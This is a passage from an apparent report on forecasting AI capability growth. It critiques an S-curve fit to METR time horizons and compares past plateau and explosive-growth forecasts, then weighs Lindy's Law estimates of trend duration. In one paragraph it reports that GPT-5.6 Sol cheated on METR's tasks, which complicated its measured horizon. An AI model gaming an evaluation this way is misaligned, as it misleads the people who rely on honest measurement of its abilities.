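Ge and colleagues concede much of this. They call the comparison of errors "not fair" because the fits minimised different things, and they acknowledge that their models have more parameters. They note that they tested every curve on the same data they fitted it to, which they consider unavoidable with so few AI models. They don't discuss how little influence the older AI models have on a fit to horizons measured in minutes.

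The scores for their more complex models give another reason to distrust the comparison. They fitted those models to the results of individual tasks but again compared errors in minutes. The product of two S-curves scored 203.69, much worse than the single S-curve. A version that replaced both S-curves with exponentials scored 2,874.67, over eight times METR's error. This poor score shows how badly a model fitted to task results can match the horizons in minutes. It isn't evidence that exponential growth fits badly, because that version can reproduce a single exponential by setting the reasoning term to zero.

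### The missing model

Claude Opus 4.5 isn't among the 15 models. METR added it to its public chart, with a horizon of 289 minutes on the original tasks, on 19 December 2025, more than seven weeks before the date on the preprint. The paper gives no reason for leaving it out. The team may have downloaded METR's data before then.

The omission matters because a curve fitted to time horizons in minutes depends heavily on the newest models. If we add Claude Opus 4.5 to the eight models above and refit in minutes, the S-curve loses its advantage. The best-fitting S-curve is then practically an exponential, with no ceiling near the data.

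This doesn't show that growth was exponential. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 4.5 came out within a week of each other, with measured horizons of 173 and 289 minutes, and the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was wide enough that its true horizon could still have been below the fitted ceiling. But the data were never strong evidence for a ceiling if one uncertain measurement can remove it from the fit.

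METR's correction of March 2026 doesn't strengthen the case for the S-curve either. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that, until then, the regression behind each horizon included an extra penalty term, so it didn't find the best-fitting values. The February paper used horizons containing this error. Since the correction lowered recent horizons more than older ones, it would tend to lower the fitted ceiling.

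### The same mistake in favour of a singularity

A dispute on the forum LessWrong, soon after GPT-5's release in August 2025, shows that mixing scales can also favour explosive growth. One user fitted METR's horizons with a hyperbolic curve,

h = C/(t₀ − t)^q,

which reaches infinity at the date t₀. The larger q is, the later that date. With q equal to 1, 2 and 3, the horizon became infinite in November 2025, May 2026 and November 2026 respectively. The user considered values above 3 implausible. For q = 2, the curve's total squared error was 0.21, against 1.29 for an exponential, so the user concluded that forecasters should consider earlier dates for very capable AI.

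Another user read the code and found that the hyperbolic curve was fitted by minimising errors in the horizon itself, while the exponential was fitted by minimising errors in the horizon's logarithm. The comparison then used errors in the horizon for both. As in the S-curve comparison, the exponential did worse on a measure that only the other curve had been fitted to minimise.

Giving both curves the same goal reversed the result:

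| What both fits minimised | Error of the exponential | Error of the hyperbola (q = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error in the horizon | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Squared error in its logarithm | 1.29 | 6.9 |

The exponential won either way, and the first user accepted the correction.

The critic also tried an S-curve and a double exponential, in which the growth rate grows exponentially. By eye, both looked about as good as the exponential. The S-curve had a lower total error, as one might expect from its extra parameters. The critic therefore recommended the exponential only for short-term forecasts.

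All three dates on which the horizon was predicted to become infinite have passed without a singularity. According to Newsroom America, METR's update of 20 November 2026, five days after the last date, still showed an exponential trend on tasks whose results a computer can check. The same mismatch had made a plateau look likely in one analysis and a singularity in another, and new models have since exceeded the plateau forecast.

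### What later models scored

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the preprint. The table compares that model and two others with the reconstructed ceiling of 210 minutes.

| Model | Date of METR's result | 50% horizon | Multiple of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 December 2025 | 289 minutes | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 February 2026 | about 12 hours | 3.4 |
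| GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating as failure | 26 June 2026 | 11.3 hours | 3.2 |

METR's David Rein called the Claude Opus 4.6 estimate "extremely noisy", according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence of what it couldn't do. But the uncertainty is mostly about how high the horizon might be. Cotra gives a 95% interval that starts at 5.3 hours, well above the ceiling of three and a half hours.

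The comparison also mixes two sets of tasks, because METR had enlarged its suite in January. Among the 2025 models that METR measured on both suites, horizons rose by 7% to 55%. Raising the ceiling by 55%, the increase for GPT-5, would bring it to about 5.4 hours, at the bottom of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6. Any of the other increases would leave it below the interval. Errors in the human task times wouldn't close the gap between the ceiling and the later horizons if they affected all tasks equally, because the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found for such errors would scale both.

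METR had more trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon because the model cheated on tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those attempts, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust, but even the lowest was more than three times the S-curve's ceiling. By late 2026, Faisal reported frontier horizons of about a work week, more than ten times the ceiling.

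In May 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gave the February forecast first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall of Fame", a list of trends that forecasters had wrongly expected to level off.

The old exponential also underpredicted Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in early February 2026. For that date, the reconstructed S-curve gives a horizon of 3.1 hours, and doubling every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives just under four. Both figures are below the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6, so the result is evidence for faster growth than METR's original trend as well as evidence against the plateau.

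### Which S-curves are still possible?

The later measurements rule out a ceiling of about three and a half hours. They also contradict the paper's claim that the data don't support exponential growth "even in shorter-term horizons". That claim remained after peer review, and the version presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, had the firmer title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, although the authors still wrote in the abstract that they weren't trying to make a rigorous forecast.

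The model with base and reasoning capability allowed more growth. Ge and colleagues found that its projection stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives a horizon of about six hours on that date. Reasoning capability, R, had just reached half its maximum, and going from one half to 1 multiplies the horizon by

(1 + γ₂)/(1 + γ₂/2),

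which is always less than 2. If base capability had nearly levelled off by then, the ceiling was therefore at most about 13 hours. A horizon of a work week is well above that too.

But a logistic curve with a much higher ceiling would still fit, because growth would have slowed too little so far for METR to detect. The failure of one low ceiling is almost no evidence for or against a ceiling at one working year.

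The idea that progress depends on breakthroughs has also not been ruled out, partly because it is hard to test. If growth continues past the predicted plateau, supporters of the idea can say that a third technology has arrived and add another S-curve. To make the idea testable, they would have to say in advance what counts as a new technology and how far the existing ones can go. Ge and colleagues specified how far the existing ones can go when they fitted ceilings, which is why results from later models could prove those ceilings wrong.

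## How have past forecasts of levelling off and of endless growth turned out?

Forecasters have predicted ceilings that growth later passed, and they have predicted continued growth where it later slowed or stopped. Either mistake can look like a good forecast for decades. A logistic curve for the US population stayed within 4% of the census for thirty years before the population passed the curve's ceiling. World population was still keeping pace in the early 1990s with a curve that reached infinity in November 2026. Tests on dozens of technologies favour simple curves over complicated ones, but they don't show that adding a ceiling improves forecasts. In AI, most forecasts since 2025 have underestimated the pace of progress.

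### The US population passes its ceiling

In 1920 the biologist Raymond Pearl and the statistician Lowell Reed fitted a logistic curve to the US censuses from 1790 to 1910. They expected a ceiling because, they argued, a population in a limited area grows in proportion both to its size and to the unused capacity to support more people (quoted in Shulman, 1997, *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation*). That argument doesn't give the size of the capacity, so they estimated the ceiling from the census counts. Their estimate was 197 million people, with the curve's inflection point in 1914, just after their data ended.

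The curve did well at first. In *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940) reported that it was 1.6% too high for 1920, 0.3% too low for 1930 and 3.7% too high for 1940. They couldn't tell whether the last miss was temporary or the start of a new trend, but they refitted the curve with the three new censuses anyway, and the ceiling fell to 184 million. The population passed both ceilings in the 1960s.

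The table compares the two curves with the counts in Texas A&M University's *U.S. Population Data*. It also shows an exponential that continues the 1900 to 1910 growth rate of 21% per decade. All figures are in millions.

| Year | Logistic of 1920 | Logistic of 1940 | Exponential | Census |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 149 | 144 | 197 | 151 |
| 1970 | 168 | 160 | 289 | 203 |
| 2000 | 185 | 174 | 512 | 281 |

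Refitting the US population curve with thirty more years of data produced a worse forecast. Births and immigration had dropped temporarily during the Depression, which made the population look as if it were approaching a ceiling. A logistic curve fitted to every census up to 2000 has a ceiling of 443 million, more than twice either of the earlier estimates.

But the exponential did worse than both logistics. The original logistic's forecast for 2000 was a third too low, while the exponential's was 82% too high. Pearl and Reed were right that growth was slowing, since the population grew by 36% in the 1850s but only 21% in the 1900s. Because this slowdown was already visible in the data, a model with the wrong ceiling forecast better than a model with none. METR's time horizons have grown faster since 2024 than before, so an AI forecaster has no similar slowdown to rely on.

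### Solar power and oil

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, underestimated solar power for well over a decade. Its annual outlooks from 2002 to 2010 projected that the world would add between 1 and 5 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2015, but the world added 50, according to *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017) from Greenpeace's news site, Unearthed. In the 2018 outlook's baseline scenario, demand for solar panels declined steadily until 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). Solar often grew more in the first year of a projection than the IEA had projected for 25 years later, according to pv magazine's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020).

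*A quick investigation of solar PV projections* traces the error to the IEA's main scenario, which held annual installations at their current level. Each new edition started from a higher level and again held it constant. Constant installations add the same amount of capacity every year, so the IEA's curve for total capacity was linear and unbounded, but still far too low.

The IEA replies that these are scenarios showing where existing policies would lead, not forecasts. But constant policies don't imply constant installations when panels keep getting cheaper. The agency has also had to raise the forecasts it does publish. Gabbatiss (2022), in *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*, calculated that the agency's December 2022 forecast for growth in renewables was 76% higher than its forecast two years earlier. New policies account for some of that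 increase.

Forecasting a ceiling worked better for US oil, at least for the first fifty years. In 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, forecast that US oil production would peak between 1965 and 1970. He assumed that the country would eventually produce 150 to 200 billion barrels in total, and that cumulative production would follow an S-curve up to that ceiling. Annual production would therefore rise to a peak and then fall.

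US oil production did peak in 1970, at 9.6 million barrels a day, and by 2008 it had fallen to about 5 million. Then horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing let companies extract oil from shale. Production passed its old peak in 2018 and exceeded 13 million barrels a day in 2024. Hubbert had a physical reason for his ceiling, which Ge and colleagues lacked for their S-curve of AI time horizons. But the amount of recoverable oil depends on technology as well as geology.

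### Infinite population on 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ. They reasoned that people cooperate, so a larger population can protect itself better and grow faster. If N is the population and t the year, their curve was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

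The denominator reaches zero on 13 November 2026, with an estimated uncertainty of five and a half years either way. The historical estimates typically differed from the curve by only 7%.

The forecast held up for a long time. Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, about halfway to the predicted date. *End of the world in 2026?* shows that it fell behind the curve around 2000.

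| Middle of the year | Population on the curve | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 29 billion | 7.9 billion |

The predicted date passed with about 8.3 billion people alive.

The forecast's failure showed up in the growth rate much earlier than in the total population. The curve required growth to keep rising, from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 3% in 1994. Actual growth peaked at about 2% in the late 1960s, fell below the curve's rate in the mid-1970s, and was half the required rate by 1994. The population was still on schedule because it had earlier grown faster than the curve, and that lead took about 25 years to disappear.

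The official airspeed record stopped growing much more abruptly. It rose from 976 km/h in 1945 to 3,332 km/h in 1965, doubling about every 11 years. At that pace it would now be around 160,000 km/h, four times the speed needed to escape Earth's gravity. But the record is still the 3,530 km/h that an SR-71 spy plane reached in 1976.

Astral Codex Ten attributes the airspeed record to three or four successive technologies, such as propellers and turbojets, and says progress stopped when nobody had enough economic reason to develop the next one. Faster flight was physically possible. The X-15, a rocket plane launched from a bomber, flew at 7,274 km/h in 1967, but the official record doesn't count such flights. A series of S-curves can therefore end because nobody will pay for the next technology, even when engineers know how to build it.

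### Tests on dozens of technologies

Judging how often a forecasting method works requires many cases. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six formulas on the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They used hindcasting, which checks forecasts against later data, as Epoch AI did with its eight curves.

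The two best-known formulas were

Moore's law: cost ∝ e^(−mt)

Wright's law: cost ∝ x^(−w)

where t is time, x is cumulative production, and m and w are constants for each technology. Under Moore's law in this general form, cost falls by the same percentage every year. Under Wright's law, it falls by the same percentage every time cumulative production doubles.

Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. The two are hard to separate because production usually grows exponentially. If production x grows as e^(gt), Wright's law becomes cost ∝ e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with m = wg. Their forecasts differ only when the growth rate of production changes. Likewise, extrapolating AI capability over time and extrapolating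 it over compute give similar answers until the growth rate of compute changes.

Extra parameters made the forecasts worse. A formula that combined Moore's and Wright's laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Another, which added annual production to Wright's law, made worse long-range forecasts. Among the remaining formulas, forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

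Nagy and colleagues also expected large errors. Using data up to 2009 on the cost of electricity from home solar panels, they expected their forecast for 2020 to be off by a factor of two and their forecast for 2030 by a factor of about five.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how such errors grow. They modelled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by an average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. Suppose a forecaster estimates the average change from the last m years and forecasts τ years ahead. The expected squared error is then proportional to

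τ + τ²/m.

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in the estimated pace. The second is larger when the forecast extends further ahead than the data extend back (τ > m). The faster trend in AI time horizons began in 2024, so it has less than three years of data. If AI progress behaves like these costs, error in the estimated pace affects forecasts from that trend for 2030 and later more than future shocks do.

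Farmer and Lafond checked the formula against 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, with m set to 5. Errors grew with the forecast horizon τ about as predicted, but were larger than independent shocks would produce. To match the size of the errors, Farmer and Lafond had to assume that a good or bad year tends to carry over into the next.

They also found no significant bias in either direction in exponential forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, technologies tended to improve slightly more slowly than forecast. This is only weak evidence for an eventual slowdown, because few technologies had records long enough to test for one.

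### Do curves with a ceiling forecast better?

In *Forecasting with growth curves* (1995), Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam tested curves that level off, which neither of the tests above included. They fitted 17 growth curves to 20 years of data from each of 25 series on telephone ownership in 15 countries, then forecast the next 10 or 11 years. The simple logistic, a variant called the local logistic, and the Gompertz curve significantly outperformed more elaborate S-curves.

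That is a good reason to prefer a simple S-curve to an elaborate one, but it doesn't show that S-curves beat exponentials. Telephones also suit S-curves unusually well, because a forecaster can count the households still without a phone. Nobody can make a similar count for AI capability.

Forecasters also struggle to choose among 29 published models. Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, tested all 29 on artificial data. They found it easier to identify a class of curves with similar inflection points than the single best curve, and combined forecasts tended to beat individual ones. The choice is difficult partly because the curve that fits best does not necessarily forecast best, according to Meade in *Applications of Diffusion Models in Telecommunications*. He also warned that forecasts made before the inflection point are highly uncertain.

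In a later review, *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations*, Meade and Islam (2001) concluded that no single S-curve is best for every process, and that forecasts with a fixed ceiling estimated from the data are hard to beat. They also recommended judging a curve by its short-term forecasts. That advice works for choosing between S-curves that are already bending, but helps much less in telling an exponential from a logistic that is still far below its ceiling.

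### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared recent AI forecasts, including his own, with what happened. He found that superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

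| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
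| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's two forecasts in the table were higher than most other people's. Predictions about GDP and employment held up better, as most forecasters rightly expected little effect so far. Todd thinks his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for frontier AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

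He gives two main reasons for his misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly test scores rise from a low starting point. About the same amount of progress that raises a score from 2% to 4% can raise it from 10% to 20%, whereas he had expected a rise from 10% to closer to 12%. Extending the early part of a test's S-curve in a straight line therefore produces forecasts that are too low.

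Cotra corrected one of her forecasts within weeks. In mid-January 2026, when the best measured 50% horizon was about five hours, she predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. She gave a 20% chance that it would be under about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be over about 40. The trend since 2019 implied slightly under 20 hours, and she had added a little in case the recent faster pace continued.

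Claude Opus 4.6 then reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February. Of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

If the horizon was about 40 hours in late November and doubles every 3.6 months, it will be about 52 hours at the end of the year. That is roughly twice her first forecast and half her second. Single measurements can be off by a factor of two, so we can't tell which forecast was closer, but her correction may well have been too large.

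Cotra had another reason to expect fast growth. People can usually split a month-long software project into smaller tasks, but splitting a one-hour task is much harder. If AI systems could reliably do 80-hour tasks, teams of them might handle projects of almost any length, and the horizon could start to grow superexponentially. She doubted that this would fully work, and so far the trend has stayed exponential.

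The steepest well-known forecast was slightly too fast. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, from April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research in 2027. The group estimates that actual progress has been about 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, depending on which measures it includes and how it averages them. At 75%, progress that takes 12 months in the scenario takes 16 in reality. Todd counts it among the most accurate forecasts. Its revenue forecast was too low, at $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year.

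The group is grading its own predictions, and it has dropped some of the older ones from the score. Until 2027 the scenario looks much like fast exponential growth, so a good score so far is little evidence for its most distinctive claim, the explosion that follows.

### Chosen examples and short winning streaks

Lists of famous errors don't show how often each kind of error happens. Astral Codex Ten's "Hall Of Fame" includes only forecasts in which a trend levels off too soon: those for solar power, the S-curve for AI time horizons, and repeated United Nations projections of falling birth rates. Someone could make a similar list of failed forecasts of continued growth, such as the population hyperbola and extrapolations of airspeed. To compare the two kinds of forecast, someone would have to collect them before knowing the outcomes, including the correct ones that would otherwise be forgotten.

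Selection affects the systematic tests too. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, among them nuclear power, which had become more expensive. That made sense for a study of improving technologies, but a forecaster in the past couldn't have known which technologies would keep improving. Forecasts made at the time would therefore probably have had larger errors and been too optimistic more often.

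The AI forecasts in Todd's comparison mostly reflect the same burst of progress, so their five misses in the same direction are much weaker evidence than five independent misses would be. They also cover a short period. Suppose a forecaster gives equal odds to two possibilities: growth continues indefinitely, or it stops at a random moment in the next ten years. Even under the second, growth has an 85% chance of lasting another 18 months, so seeing it last that long raises the probability of indefinite growth only from 50% to 54%.

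The same 18 months provide much more evidence about the pace of growth than about a ceiling. A forecaster who expected a three-hour horizon at the end of 2026 and saw it in April has good reason to raise their estimate of the growth rate, whether or not they expect a ceiling.

After any period of fast growth, the forecasters who predicted the fastest growth will have the best scores. The curve that predicted an infinite world population by 2026 would also have scored well in 1987, when the actual population was still above the curve's prediction.

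## How long should a trend be expected to last when its causes are unclear?

Forecasters who can't explain a trend can still use its age to estimate how much longer it will last. In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten that, by default, they should expect such a trend to last about as long again as it already has. Dating the rapid growth of AI from 2019, he estimated that it would last about seven more years, with a 22% chance of ending within two. The rule is a fair starting point for short forecasts, but the result depends heavily on the start date, and forecasters know too much about AI's inputs to rely on age alone. The rule also doesn't predict whether AI progress would slow down, stop or speed up when the trend ends.

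### The geyser

Alexander agrees that the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what drives it. AI forecasters know some of the drivers, such as the cost of data centres, but they don't know how long researchers will keep finding ways around data shortages, or why scaling works at all. For "conditions of true ignorance", he recommends Lindy's Law.

He asks readers to imagine a geyser with a sign giving the time since its last eruption. If the sign reads ten minutes, his rule gives an 86% chance of an eruption within the next hour. If it reads 100,000 years, the chance is about one in 900 million, because the visitor would have to arrive in the last hour of an enormous wait.

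### From the Berlin Wall to a formula

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott had the same idea at the Berlin Wall in 1969, as Caves (2000) recounts in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*. The Wall was eight years old, and Gott assumed he was visiting at a random moment in its life. That gave a 50% chance that between a quarter and three quarters of its life had passed, in which case it would stand for another 2⅔ to 24 years. It fell 20 years later. Gott published the method in 1993 and based it on the Copernican principle, the idea that an observer's position is probably not special.

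Let t be a trend's age, s a number of further years and T its total lifetime. If the present is a random moment in that lifetime, t/T is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The trend lasts more than s further years if T is greater than t + s, or equivalently if t/T is less than t/(t + s). Therefore

P(lasts more than s further years) = t/(t + s).

With t = 7 and s = 2 this is 7/9, which leaves Alexander's 22% chance of an end within two years.

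The philosopher Toby Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, gets the same formula without a random visit. Suppose a trend has a constant hazard rate, k, so that it is equally likely to end in any year it reaches, but nobody knows k. If every value from zero to some maximum K is equally likely, the chance of surviving to age t is the average of e^(−kt) over those values:

(1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt) ≈ 1/(Kt).

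Dividing the chance of reaching age t + s by the chance of reaching age t gives t/(t + s) again. In this model, the trend's survival is evidence that k was low all along, but the trend doesn't become more durable with age.

Both derivations give a special case of the Pareto distribution, in which a trend of age t ends within s more years with probability

1 − (t/(t + s))^a.

A larger exponent a means that old trends have less advantage over young ones. The table shows three values for a seven-year-old trend.

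| Exponent a | Median remaining life | Mean remaining life | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21 years | infinite | 12% |
| 1 | 7 years | infinite | 22% |
| 2 | 2.9 years | 7 years | 40% |

Alexander writes that the trend should continue "on average" for another seven years. When a is 1, that is true of the median, but the mean is infinite because a few trends last so long that they outweigh all the others. A forecaster who wants a mean of seven years has to set a to 2, which raises the chance that the trend ends within two years to 40%.

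The exponent a depends on how trends end. If the hazard rate rises in proportion to age, and its scale is again unknown, Ord's method gives a = 2. If the hazard rate rises exponentially, as it does for people in old age, the Lindy effect disappears. AI progress has needed several times as much compute each year, so its hazard rate could be rising quickly too. Alexander himself wonders what a Pareto distribution means for AI.

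### Which start date?

Alexander calls 2019 a somewhat arbitrary start for the era of scaling. Other dates are just as easy to defend.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years | Median end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012: neural networks start winning image-recognition contests | 14 years | 12.5% | 2040 |
| 2017: the transformer, the design behind today's language models | 9 years | 18% | 2035 |
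| 2019: the era of scaling | 7 years | 22% | 2033 |
| 2024: progress speeds up | 2 years | 50% | 2028 |

Alexander applied the same rule to AI breakthroughs in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. Some sceptics think human-level AI needs a breakthrough as large as language models or as deep learning. Language models had arrived nine years earlier and deep learning sixteen, so he estimated a median wait of nine years for another breakthrough as large as the first and sixteen for one as large as the second, with a 25% chance of each arriving within about three and five years, respectively. He considers these waits upper bounds because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast.

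The last row of the table is the most problematic. Alexander writes that a forecaster should count from the last time the trend changed shape. It last did so in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the ECI to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024. A forum post, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, puts the start of METR's faster trend in February or March, months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Counting from these dates to when Alexander wrote gives a 47% to 56% chance that the pace would change again within two years, more than double his figure.

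The right age depends on what the forecaster wants to predict. Capability has kept rising since at least 2019, so seven years is a defensible age for forecasting when it will stop. The current pace began only with the 2024 change. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed since October 2025, the pace at that company is younger still, and by November 2026 the rule gave it a 65% chance of changing within two years. Every acceleration restarts the count, which makes the new pace seem likely to change soon.

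A forecaster can avoid that by using the whole record instead of only the time since the last change. Under Ord's assumptions, the probability of exactly one change in seven years at rate k is proportional to k·e^(−7k). Averaging e^(−2k), the chance of no change in two years, with those weights gives (7/9)², or about 60%. That leaves about a 40% chance of a change, between Alexander's 22% and the table's 50%. The result is the same whenever in the seven years the change happened, but it depends on counting only one change, and a forecaster who looks for smaller ones will find more.

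### Years or compute?

The rule also assumes that calendar time is the right measure of age. Alexander had criticised that assumption two years earlier, in a reply to the writer Freddie deBoer. DeBoer had argued that because a human lifetime is a tiny part of human history, ours is very unlikely to include a civilisation-altering change. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* that this reasoning works for asteroid strikes, which are equally likely in any century, but not for inventions, which depend on economic and technical progress.

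The same objection applies to AI trends. Suppose the present is a random point in the total training compute that developers will use before the trend ends, instead of a random point in time. If the total used so far grows 3.3-fold a year, it doubles in seven months, so the trend's median remaining life is seven months instead of seven years. The chance that it ends within two years is 91%.

Alexander preferred to measure relative growth, in which each doubling counts equally. As long as compute doubles at a steady rate, counting doublings since 2019 gives the same answer as counting years. Relative growth seems a more sensible measure for AI, since capability has risen with the logarithm of compute on an index like the ECI. But a forecaster has to know something about the causes of progress to choose this measure, and the rule was meant for people who don't know the causes.

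### Caves's dogs

The physicist Carlton Caves thought Gott applied his rule far too widely. In December 1999, to challenge him to a bet, Caves listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his department, six of them over ten years old. Gott's rule gave each of the six a 50% chance of living to twice its age, so Caves offered to bet $1,000 per dog that it wouldn't, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, reported that all six dogs had died and that he would have won every bet.

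Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, answered that the formula works for a random dog, while the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition. He also cited his record of predictions. On the day he published the method, he noted the ages of 44 plays running in New York. By 2016, according to Ord, 42 had closed, all within the 95% ranges Gott had predicted, and the ranges had also held for 94% of 313 world leaders.

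But those ranges run from 1/39 of the trend's present age to 39 times it. For a seven-year-old trend, that means from about two months to 273 years. Ord also shows that if someone estimated each person's remaining life once a year throughout their life, always guessing that it equals their current age, half the estimates would be too high and half too low, whatever the pattern of lifespans. The estimates would be far too low for babies and far too high for the elderly. A good record across many cases therefore doesn't make the rule accurate for any one of them.

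Caves located the mistake in the step from an unknown age to a known one. Before anyone looks up a dog's age, it is equally likely to be in either half of its life. Once the age t is known, the chance of surviving s more years is

Π(t + s)/Π(t),

where Π(t) is the chance, judged beforehand, that a dog lives at least to age t. This equals t/(t + s) only if Π(t) is proportional to 1/t. That is the right prior, in Caves's view, only for something with no identifiable time scale. Dogs have one, because hardly any live past twenty.

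Ord's unknown hazard rate produces this prior, since it makes the chance of reaching age t about 1/(Kt). Particular beliefs about how trends end can therefore justify the rule despite Caves's objection, but the randomness of the moment of observation can't. That moment isn't random for AI anyway, because people ask about the trend when it has recently become so steep. Gott wouldn't use his formula at a wedding for a similar reason, since the guests have come specifically to see a marriage begin.

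### If the hazard rate is known

The Lindy effect also disappears if the hazard rate is constant and known. Caves gives the example of an atom that has been in an excited state for 15 minutes, when such states last 20 minutes on average. Gott's rule gives it a 20% chance of staying excited for another hour, but the true chance is 5%, the same as for an atom that has just been excited.

If AI trends were known to break at a constant rate, once every seven years on average, the chance of a break within two years would be 25%, close to Alexander's 22%. The difference is larger over twenty years, when the constant rate gives a 94% chance of a break and Lindy's Law gives 74%. If the trend survived another seven years, the constant rate would still give a 25% chance of a break in the next two, but Lindy's Law would give 12.5%.

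The rate at which trends break has to come from the record of similar trends, and people can disagree about whether AI capability belongs with the costs of computer chips, with all technologies, or with booms in investment. The choice even affects whether the Lindy effect applies. Ord points out that radioactive isotopes show the effect only as a group, because it comes from not knowing which isotope one has. The tests on dozens of technologies in the last section don't supply a rate, since they measured the size of forecast errors, not how often trends broke.

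### Forecasters aren't ignorant about AI

Ord warns that Gott's argument depends on "knowing exactly nothing" beyond how long something has already lasted. Gott accepts that more information can improve a forecast, and his example of Bill Clinton, who had been US president for 127 days in May 1993, shows by how much.

| Information used | 95% range for Clinton's remaining time in office |
|---|---|
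| His 127 days in office | 3 to 4,953 days |
| The terms of earlier presidents | 72 to 4,295 days |
| Constitutional rules and the rates at which presidents die, resign or lose elections | 226 to 2,796 days |

Clinton left office after 2,795 days, when his second term ended. A forecaster who knew about the two-term limit could have predicted that Clinton would probably leave on that date if he won re-election.

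Growth in AI spending has no such fixed end, but it has an approximate time scale. If Anthropic's spending on compute kept quadrupling annually, it would reach trillions of dollars a year before 2030. Alexander himself notes that forecasters who study the inputs expect scaling to continue at its current rate for a few more years and are unsure what happens after that.

The rule gives a seven-year-old trend a 12.5% chance of ending in the next year, falling to 8% in the fifth year if the trend lasts that long. Forecasts based on inputs show nearly the opposite pattern, with a break unlikely at first and more likely around the end of the decade. The rule is more useful for the part of progress that nobody can model, such as how long researchers will keep finding new methods.

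### What happens after the break?

Even if we knew when a trend would end, we wouldn't know which curve would follow it. The table again assumes a 40-hour horizon on 20 November 2026 that doubles every 3.6 months. It shows the chance that the trend breaks before AI reaches each threshold, first dating the trend from GPT-2's release in February 2019 and then from April 2024.

| Threshold | Date if the pace holds | Chance of an earlier break, counting from 2019 | Chance of an earlier break, counting from 2024 |
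|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks (167 hours) | early July 2027 | 7% | 19% |
| Year-long tasks (2,000 hours) | end of July 2028 | 18% | 39% |

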